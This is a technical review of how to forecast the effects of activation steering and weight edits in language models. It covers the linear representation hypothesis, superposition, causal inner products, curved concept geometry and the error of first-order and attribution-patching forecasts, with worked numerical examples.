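# Forecasting the effects of weight and activation edits in language models before making them

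## What an edit changes and what a forecast must say

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, and on activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or rewording the prompt, but they can also edit its activations or weights directly. An activation edit changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit makes a lasting change to chosen weights, usually to alter one fact or behaviour. Both require little computation compared with retraining, and both tend to have unintended effects. Researchers have mostly found these side effects by making the edit and checking what changed. Forecasting them means working out from the unedited model what the edit will do.

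### Two edits that went partly wrong

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, edited the activations of three open-weight chat models. They took directions in activation space that correspond to sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up), and subtracted them while the models wrote. The trait scores fell below 6% on every model, as intended, and coherence stayed above 89% in all cases but one. When they subtracted the hallucination direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the strongest setting, coherence dropped to 40%, a failure that anyone checking only the trait score would have missed.

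In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix to change one fact, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in the small model GPT-2-medium. After the edit, a prompt that mentioned the Louvre also led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Over many such edits, they tested neighbouring facts that should not have changed. GPT-2-medium ranked the right answer above the edit's answer on 75% of prompts before editing and on 72% after. They then put the edited statement in front of each prompt. This addition alone lowered the unedited model's score to 46%, but the edited models fell to 11%.

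Larger models have the same problem. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits to Llama3-8B, one of which had Tirana, the capital of Albania, as its target. The edited model drifted toward Albania, Belarus and the USSR on unrelated prompts, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional personality test based only on the model's next-token preference for "Yes" or "No" showed almost no change. The researchers found the drift only when they compared longer passages of free text from the original and edited models. A forecast of "no side effects" therefore means little unless it specifies the prompts and the test.

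### The parts of the model that matter here

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, write the update at layer $l$ as

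$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the attention part of the layer and $m^l$ the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so it is the route by which an edit at one token reaches later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It normalises the vector, multiplies it by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. (The equation simplifies a little: in many models the MLP receives the stream after attention has already added its share.)

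The additions make forecasting easier because they carry a change to the stream at one layer forward to the next. The nonlinear steps make it harder because a later layer may cancel the change, amplify it or hardly respond to it, and doubling the change may not double the response.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

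$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. Whether a reader would notice depends on the gap between the logits. If the correct token's logit is 5 higher than another token's, adding 1 to the lower logit still leaves that token rarely chosen. The model appends each token it picks to the text and runs again, so one changed token early on can change the rest of the reply. This makes whole replies harder to forecast than next-token probabilities.

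Forecasters also need a few standard measures. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in an activation or weight matrix, and each slope gives the rate at which some chosen output changes when that number moves slightly. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and -1 when they are opposed. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, for instance the forecast order of side effects and the measured order. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

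$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a forecast swaps the top two of five behaviours but ranks the rest correctly, it scores 0.9. The score depends only on the order, so it is still 0.9 if every predicted size is also wrong by a factor of ten.

### How the two kinds of edit enter the model

The usual recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 50 of each. They ran the model on all of them, recorded the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

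$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ is the average activation over the texts that show the behaviour, and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ is the average over those that lack it. To steer, they replaced $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at every generation step, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, then $v$ is (2, 0), and steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ moves an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4).

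*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the recipe on the grounds that many behaviours lie along roughly linear directions in the residual stream, so a shift along the direction should shift the behaviour. This is one form of the linear representation hypothesis. The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them. If the positive texts also happen to be longer, the vector will partly encode length as well as the behaviour.

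The strength of steering matters as much as its direction. Fan and colleagues show this with a vector for emojis and the prompt "What is machine learning?" The model gives a plain answer when the steering is too weak, an answer with emojis when it works, and a string of emojis when it is too strong. A value of $\alpha$ also doesn't carry over between studies. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scaled every vector to unit length and corrected for the layer, but the widest range of strengths that left the text intact still varied by behaviour, from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

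A weight edit enters differently, because its effect depends on the input. One edit in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) changes a single column of the second MLP matrix $W$ in layer 23, the column that belongs to intermediate unit 507. If $a$ is the vector of intermediate activations, the edited matrix gives

$$W'a = Wa - \alpha\, a_{507}\, u$$

Here $u$ is a vector that the editor built by contrasting tokens of doubt with tokens of progress. The edit subtracts an amount proportional to unit 507's activation, so it does nothing where the unit is at zero. Steering with a fixed $\alpha v$ instead adds the same vector regardless of the text.

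### Four things a forecaster can state

A forecaster can predict whether the target will change, what else will change, in which direction, and by how much. A method may be good at one of these predictions and poor at another.

Whether an edit will have its intended effect is already uncertain. Fan and colleagues steered successfully in only 11% to 23% of attempts, averaged over all the strengths they tried, depending on the model and on how they made the vector. For a weight edit, the new fact should also hold across rephrasings and contexts, an aim that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) calls generality. The target also needs a precise definition, because changing a model's replies doesn't necessarily improve them. When Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, steered a model that gives personal advice, the mix of comforting and challenging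 replies changed, but the quality of the advice did not reliably improve.

A forecast must also cover side effects, which can be larger than the intended effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports on vectors for five traits, none of which had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence vector, for example, had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations on persistence and 1.29 on autonomy. When an edit changes a fact, some of the other changes are wanted. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that if an editor changes a player's team, the facts that depend on the team should change too, but the player's nationality should not. A forecast that only lists the affected facts doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

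It is easy to get the direction of an effect wrong because two behaviours may not influence each other in the same way. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot forecast both results on its own. The direction can also depend on the test. Tang and colleagues also tried adding the sycophancy vector during further training and removing it afterwards. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks on one safety benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. A forecast that the model would become less safe would have been correct only for the first benchmark.

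A forecast of an effect's size must state the unit and the strength of the edit. Ong and colleagues had another model score replies from 1 to 4 on each behaviour. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points across the full usable range of strengths. Many published forecasts are less specific. Baser and colleagues test theirs against the absolute change in a fact's log-probability, which ignores the sign, and score it by Spearman correlation, which ignores the scale. This leaves a ranking of facts by how strongly an edit will disturb them, which is enough to decide which facts to check first but can't guarantee that a given answer will stay the same after the edit.

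### Calculating, approximating, fitting and measuring

A forecaster can calculate some effects exactly, as with the equation for $W'a$ above. One run of the unedited model on a fixed text gives $a_{507}$ at each position, and multiplication then gives the change in the layer's output. Rounding can alter the result slightly. When the editor saved the model at lower precision, one entry of the column went back to its old value. The calculation covers only the edited layer. The nonlinear layers above it also process the change, and once the model writes its own tokens, the text is no longer fixed.

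Beyond that layer, a local approximation is the next best thing. For an output $f$, such as one token's logit, the first-order forecast is

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, \nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

If the logit rises by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$ at the starting point, the forecast for $\alpha = 0.1$ is a rise of 0.2. This assumes a constant slope, so the forecast is most reliable for small edits.

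A fitted predictor uses regularities in earlier edits instead of tracing the mechanism. It can often be right and still be wrong about a particular edit. Some of these predictors have almost nothing to fit and use earlier edits only to check their accuracy. Baser and colleagues, for example, predict how much editing one fact will disturb another from the cosine similarity between the unedited model's activations for the two facts. Across 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, the Spearman correlation between this score and the measured disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92, depending on the model, the editing method and the measure. But when they changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT2-XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden moved by only 0.07, even though the two facts had a similarity of 0.88.

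Measuring means running the edited model and recording what happens. Papers don't always distinguish this from forecasting, so it helps to check whether any of a method's inputs come from running the edit. For example, Fan and colleagues' predictor estimates whether steering will succeed from the first few tokens of a reply, but the model generates those tokens with the steering vector switched on, so the estimate is an early measurement. A search for the right steering strength guided by this predictor reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the predictor can't help someone who has to decide before running the edit.

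Ong and colleagues sort their methods by what each requires. Their main forecaster needs the steering vector, the model and ordinary unsteered text. One comparison method feeds the activation change from a real steered run into the same final step, so they rightly treat it as a diagnostic. Another copies the side effects of the most similar behaviour already measured. It can forecast a new edit without running it, but only after the other behaviours have been measured, which took about 128,000 generated replies per model. The choice of settings can also depend on measured results. The best version of cosine similarity differed between their models, and they could identify it only by looking at the side effects it was meant to predict.

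The tasks below run from the assumptions behind a forecast to the trial that checks it.

| Task | Kind of edit | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a behaviour really follows a direction | Activation | Tests of the linear assumptions |
| Forecast a small change in an output, with its error | Both | Local approximation |
| Forecast how the effect changes with steering strength | Activation | Approximation and fitting |
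| Forecast whether a vector will work on a given input | Activation | Fitted predictor |
| Forecast which other behaviours will move | Activation | Fitted predictor |
| Choose a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of directions) | Activation | Scores for comparing features |
| Work out what a changed matrix does to other inputs | Weight | Exact calculation at the edited layer |
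| Forecast which other facts will change | Weight | Similarity scores and fitted predictors |
| Check the forecast on a few cases | Both | Measurement |

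## Checking the linear assumptions behind the forecast

Most forecasts for activation edits start with a direction in activation space. For example, a forecaster might assume that moving activations along a sycophancy direction makes the model more sycophantic and changes little else. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, but that name covers several claims, and some can be true of a model when others are false.

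### Four claims under one name

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $z_i$ is how strongly a text expresses concept $i$, and $a_i$ is that concept's direction. A probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted to activations to predict a concept from them. A linear probe for concept $i$ has its own vector, $b_i$.

| Claim | In symbols | What a forecaster may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The concept has a direction | Changing only concept $i$ moves $h$ along $a_i$ | One vector can stand for the concept across texts |
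| A probe can read it | $b_i \cdot h \approx z_i$ | The layer contains the information, at least for texts like those in the probe's training data |
| Adding the direction changes it | The output from $h + \alpha a_i$ shows more of concept $i$ | Steering will move the target the right way |
| Contributions add up | $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$ | Two edits at one layer change the activation by the sum of their separate changes |

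*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes the first three, which it calls the subspace, measurement and intervention notions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formalises the fourth and shows that it does not guarantee the second.

A steering forecast depends on the third claim, and evidence for the others can't replace evidence for it. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that later layers use the information it detects.

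The fourth claim is probably too simple. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a plain sum of concept vectors is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, since both contain the same three numbers. They instead combine each item's vector with a vector for its position or grammatical role, then sum the results. Fitted to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this method explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations of each of three large language models. If this account is right, replacing "actor" with "chef" requires a different vector when the word is the subject than when it is the object, so a steering vector built from subjects may fail on objects.

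How general the hypothesis is meant to be also varies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that the failing feature was not one of the "some". They therefore ask anyone who makes the claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, and to say which of two things they mean. The first is representation formation: a linear map reads the feature $y(x)$ from the activation $h(x)$ with an average loss no greater than a stated tolerance,

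$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The second is representation use: a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the output.

How well a linear probe detects a feature can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. The survey describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello, a board game. Linear probes for "black or white piece" scored only 62% to 75%, but probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

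### Superposition and interference

Language models seem to store many more features in a layer than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, causes errors known as interference, where a measurement of one feature picks up another.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Take

$$a_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

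Their cosine similarity is 0.5. A text that expresses only feature 2, at strength 1, has the activation $a_2$. Anyone who measures feature 1 by a plain dot product with $a_1$ gets 0.5, although feature 1 is absent. The probe $b_1 = (1, -1/\sqrt{3})$ avoids this:

$$b_1 \cdot a_1 = 1, \qquad b_1 \cdot a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

It reads feature 1 correctly in every mixture of the two, and $b_2 = (0, 2/\sqrt{3})$ does the same for feature 2. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with the features "cat" and "happy". Each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

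The same numbers show why a good probe can be a bad steering vector. Adding $a_1$ to an activation raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 alone, despite the cosine of 0.5. Adding $b_1$ instead raises feature 1 by 4/3 and lowers feature 2 by 2/3, because $b_1 = \tfrac{4}{3}a_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}a_2$. In general, steering along $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the reading of feature $i$ by

$$\Delta \hat{z}_i = \alpha\, b_i \cdot v$$

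So the quantity to compute for spillover at the edited layer is the dot product of one feature's probe and the other's steering vector, not the cosine between the two steering vectors. The cosine is symmetric, but $b_i \cdot a_j$ can differ from $b_j \cdot a_i$, which is at least consistent with the one-way side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

With a third feature in the same two dimensions, perfect probes for all three are no longer possible, because $b_1$ would have to be perpendicular to two different directions. Superposition works only because few features are active in any one text. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes with a small error, and that nearly as many are necessary. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need. Non-linear decoding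 needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. The interference terms also add up over the active features, so a probe is most likely to be wrong on texts with many active features.

### The causal inner product

In the example, we already had both the probes and the steering directions. For the last layer of a real model, Park and colleagues found a way to derive one from the other. At that layer, the model computes the logit of word $y$ as $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's unembedding vector, taken from the model's last matrix.

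Take the concept male⇒female and pairs of words that differ only in it, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences between the paired unembedding vectors all point the same way, that common direction $\bar\gamma_W$ reads the concept exactly:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = c\, \lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_W, \qquad c > 0$$

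The steering direction $\bar\lambda_W$ comes instead from pairs of contexts, such as a sentence with "he" and the same sentence with "she". Adding it raises the odds of "queen" over "king". It leaves the odds unchanged for any concept that is causally separable from male⇒female, meaning one that can vary freely while male⇒female stays fixed. English⇒French is separable from male⇒female, but not from English⇒Russian.

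A causal inner product is an inner product $\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$, with $M$ symmetric and positive definite, under which the reading directions of any two causally separable concepts are at right angles:

$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z \rangle_C = 0$$

The central theorem is that this same matrix turns reading directions into steering directions, $\bar\lambda_W = M\bar\gamma_W$. The two-feature example behaves this way. Treat $b_1$ and $b_2$ as the reading directions and set

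$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.433 \\ 0.433 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $M b_1 = a_1$ and $M b_2 = a_2$. The ordinary cosine between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is -0.5, but $b_1^\top M b_2 = 0$. For a real model, the researchers use $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Computing this matrix does not require running an edit.

The result rests on several assumptions:

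- The concept has two values, and the next word reveals which one applies.
- Each concept has enough causally separable partners to form, together with it, a basis of the whole space.
- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its components along the steering directions of two separable concepts are uncorrelated.
- One scale factor per dimension remains free. The researchers set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

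In tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, word pairs for every concept but one (thing⇒part) of the 27 tested lined up with a direction estimated from the concept's other pairs much better than random pairs did. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding the male⇒female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. It did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

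The right angles are weaker evidence than this intervention. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason for it. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and that rescaling the space by the inverse covariance can bring them closer to perpendicular.

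The theory also applies only to the last layer, whereas the survey finds that steering tends to work best in the middle layers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the method works only for concepts that appear in pairs of single tokens, which excludes concepts such as sycophancy.

Even at the last layer, the guarantee covers only the odds within word pairs, not the probabilities of other words. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the context "He is my". Steering toward female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged, but adding the probe vector to $\lambda$ can raise the probability of "friend" along the way. When they steered a verb toward its third-person form in Gemma-3-4B, the probability of the unrelated word "to" also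 rose. They instead propose adding the probe vector to $\phi(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$, the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors, and then finding the $\lambda$ that matches the result. They prove that, of all vectors that reach a given probe value, the one that changes the output distribution least has this form. The proof assumes that the probe is correct everywhere, and the result again applies only where a softmax follows directly.

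### Concepts on circles and curves

Some concepts have no single direction at any layer. Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles.

Adding a fixed vector can give the wrong day if the days of the week are arranged in a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday instead of Saturday, because "one day later" points in almost the opposite direction on the far side of the circle. A straight path from Monday to Thursday also passes within about a fifth of the radius of the centre, where no day is located.

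In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer-28 activations of questions with the same answer, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. When they steered along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Distance along the curve also predicted how much the output distributions for two answers differed. For ages, the correlation was 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance.

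In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same model around the weekday ring at layer 2 and found that the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The response was smooth only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output. Moving halfway toward the next day shifted the model's predicted clock time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days alike. A forecaster who expects half a step to give half the effect would be wrong here, but weekdays are a discrete concept, so ages or colours may behave differently.

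The choice of curve also matters. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), the straight path from Sunday to Wednesday and a curve fitted through averages of labelled activations both left the region where real activations lie, and only a learned path stayed inside it. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), which used artificial data with adjustable curvature, the disadvantage of straight steering grew with the curvature and the steering strength, so a straight line may still be adequate for small edits.

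### Directions that read a concept but do not control it

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared reading and control on 29 grammar tasks. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and its partner, "The authors near the senators", by "are". The researchers found a direction with each of several methods, replaced the first sentence's component along that direction with the partner's, and measured the shift in the log odds of the two verbs. On the largest model they tested, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average shift was 3.42 for a linear probe, 2.91 for a difference of means, and 0.27 for linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two classes.

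A direction trained on the intervention itself reached 9.95, but such training can also force arbitrary answers. After a correction for this, the probe did better than the trained direction, at 3.79 against 2.48.

Newer work also finds a gap between decoding and steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes medical errors that a probe could detect but a fixed steering vector did not correct. Erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it for something. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Some steered with over 90% accuracy even though projecting them onto the vocabulary gave incoherent words, so failing to decode a direction doesn't show that it won't steer the model.

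The most useful account of the gap so far comes from Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They measure a concept by the total probability $P$ of the words that express it, and split the first-order forecast of its change into three factors:

$$\Delta P \approx \alpha\; \sigma_p(Jv)\; \sigma_p(r)\; \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

$J$ is the matrix of slopes that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, and $r$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. All the terms on the right side of the equation come from the unedited model.

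Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is the spread of the logit changes. If every logit rises equally, capacity is zero and the edit has no effect on the output. Across four models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at the median, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and a probe's direction need not lie within their span.

Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and about 0.03 when $P$ is one thousandth, so a vector can hardly promote words that are already very unlikely in the context.

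Alignment is the correlation. It changes from context to context, and where it is negative the vector suppresses its own concept.

Low capacity cut the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When the researchers trained probes only within the high-capacity directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and concept detection fell by just 3%. Many different directions can evidently read a concept about equally well, and ordinary training has no preference for the ones that control it. (Whether such measures can pick out the inputs on which steering will fail is a separate matter.)

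### Results that depend on the choice of coordinates

Directly comparing a probe $b$ with a steering vector $v$ can be misleading even though both are lists of $d$ numbers, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we rewrite every activation as $h' = Ah$, with $A$ invertible, the steering vector becomes $Av$, but the probe must become $A^{-\top}b$ to give the same reading. This preserves their dot product $b \cdot v$ but generally changes the cosine between them.

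In attention layers, the cosine between two key vectors can change without any change in what the model computes. Attention compares queries with keys by dot product, so stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to match leaves the model's output the same. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, -1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply their first coordinate by 3 and divide the queries' first coordinate by 3, every query-key product stays the same, but the cosine between the keys becomes 0.8.

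This particular freedom does not affect the residual stream, so cosines between steering vectors there remain usable. Cosines and lengths still depend on an assumed geometry, which is one reason the same $\alpha$ means different things in different studies. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that researchers should state for each claim what kind of object it concerns, how they obtained that object, and which changes of coordinates would leave the conclusion unchanged.

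### Checks to run on the unedited model

The easiest check needs only the texts used to build the steering vector. For each matched pair, it compares the activation difference with a direction estimated from the other pairs. If these differences align with that direction more closely than those of random pairs do, the matched pairs share a direction. That direction may reflect differences in length or tone, though, and the model may not use it.

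A probe should be tested on texts from a different source and compared with a probe trained on random labels, which shows how much the probe could have learned by itself. Passing both tests supports representation formation only for that model, layer, feature and dataset. Taking the dot product of a steered activation with its own steering vector is not a test, because Lee and colleagues show that this score rises by $\alpha\|v\|^2$ whatever the model does with the change.

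For additivity, write four versions of a text: with neither concept, with each one alone, and with both. Then compute

$$h_{\text{both}} - h_{1} - h_{2} + h_{\text{neither}}$$

The remainder should be small compared with the differences that each concept makes alone. The test is worth repeating with the words in different grammatical roles. Even if the remainder is small, the later layers may still combine the two changes non-additively.

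The dot product of one feature's probe with another feature's steering vector estimates how much steering the second feature will affect the first. Small values rule out interference only among the features tested, and only at the edited layer. If the forecast uses cosine similarities instead, they should be recomputed after rescaling by the inverse covariance. If their ranking changes, it depended partly on the choice of coordinates, but even a ranking that stays the same may still change under a different rescaling.

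When a concept's values have an order or a cycle, a forecaster can plot the average activation for each value and compare the straight-line distances between those averages with differences in the model's output. A good match makes steering along a straight line more plausible, but it doesn't show that the points in between mean anything. The forecaster can also check whether real texts ever produce activations at those points.

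The last check is to compute $Jv$ on many of the contexts in which the edit will run, and look at its size and the sign of its correlation with the target words. This check comes closest to testing control without making the edit. Even if the results agree across contexts, they hold only for a very small step, because $J$ changes as the activation moves.

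## Calculating a first-order forecast and its error

A forecaster can estimate the error of a first-order forecast before the edit by calculating how fast the slopes in $J$ change as the activation moves. Researchers have mostly tested this on activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching is the first-order forecast of that change.

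### The error term

Let $f$ be one number read from the output, such as a token's logit, and let $\delta$ be the change that an edit makes to the activation $h$. The Taylor expansion of $f$ around $h$ gives

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \underbrace{g\cdot\delta}_{\text{first-order forecast}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta}_{\text{leading error}} + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $h$, and the Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which slope $i$ changes as number $j$ changes. The first-order forecast is too low if $\delta^\top H\delta$ is positive, because the slope rises along the edit, and too high if it is negative.

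In activation patching, $\delta$ is the difference between the activations on two prompts. In steering, $\delta$ is $\alpha v$, so the forecast grows with $\alpha$ and the leading error with $\alpha^2$. Doubling the steering strength $\alpha$ therefore doubles the leading error relative to the forecast. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the same scaling for steering before an MLP and recommends small edits for this reason.

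The remainder $\Phi$ depends on how fast the curvature itself changes. Suppose that a fraction $t$ of the way along the edit, the Hessian differs from its starting value by at most $L\,t\,\|\delta\|$. Then

$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le L\|\delta\|^3\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{L\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

As an edit gets smaller, this cubic term shrinks faster than the quadratic one, so half the Hessian term is a good estimate of the error for small edits.

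### One backward pass for many candidate edits

Software calculates a gradient by starting from one output number and applying the chain rule backward through the layers. This computes the gradient at every activation along the way, so a single backward pass gives $g$ for every layer and position. Forecasting each candidate edit's effect then takes only a dot product between its $\delta$ and the stored gradient.

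Attribution patching, as Nanda described it in *Attribution Patching*, takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every candidate. Nanda estimated that attribution patching would take about 30,000 times less compute for testing each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

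The same gradient can score a thousand steering vectors at one layer, but only for one output. A forecast for a different token's logit needs another backward pass. With one edit and many outputs it is cheaper to compute $Jv$, which gives the first-order change in every logit at once. (The backward pass can also supply gradients with respect to the weights, for forecasting weight edits.)

The first-order forecast for $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is the sum of the forecasts for each edit. The real effects may not add up, because the second-order term for the combined edit includes $\delta_1^\top H\delta_2$, which neither edit produces alone.

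### A worked example

Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that $z$ is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The first token's probability is the sigmoid of $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad p' = p(1-p), \qquad p'' = p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

At $z=-2$, the sigmoid and its first and second derivatives are 0.119, 0.105 and 0.080. If an edit changes $z$ by $\delta$, the first-order forecast of the change in the sigmoid is $0.105\,\delta$, and the second-order forecast adds $0.040\,\delta^2$.

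| Edit to $z$ | True change in $p$ | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| +4 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.060 |

The correction removes most of the error for the small edit, but for the large one it overshoots, giving a forecast probability of 1.179, which is impossible. The correction assumes that the slope keeps rising at its initial rate, but the slope of a sigmoid peaks at $z=0$ and then falls.

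All the curvature here comes from the sigmoid, so predicting $z$ and then applying the sigmoid would give the exact answer in both cases. The equivalent in a language model is to forecast the logits and then apply the softmax. This helps only a little, because the layers before the logits also add curvature. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The first-order error was 40.9% for the token's probability and 33.3% for its raw logit.

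### Failures that researchers found early

Nanda saw that the approximation worked well for small pieces of the model, such as the outputs of single heads, and badly for the whole residual stream. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) later compared forecast and measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The forecasts explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the slope of the best-fit line, 0.531, suggested that the forecasts were about double the measured effects. When the researchers moved gradually from the original activation to the replacement, the effects that the forecasts had most overestimated levelled off partway.

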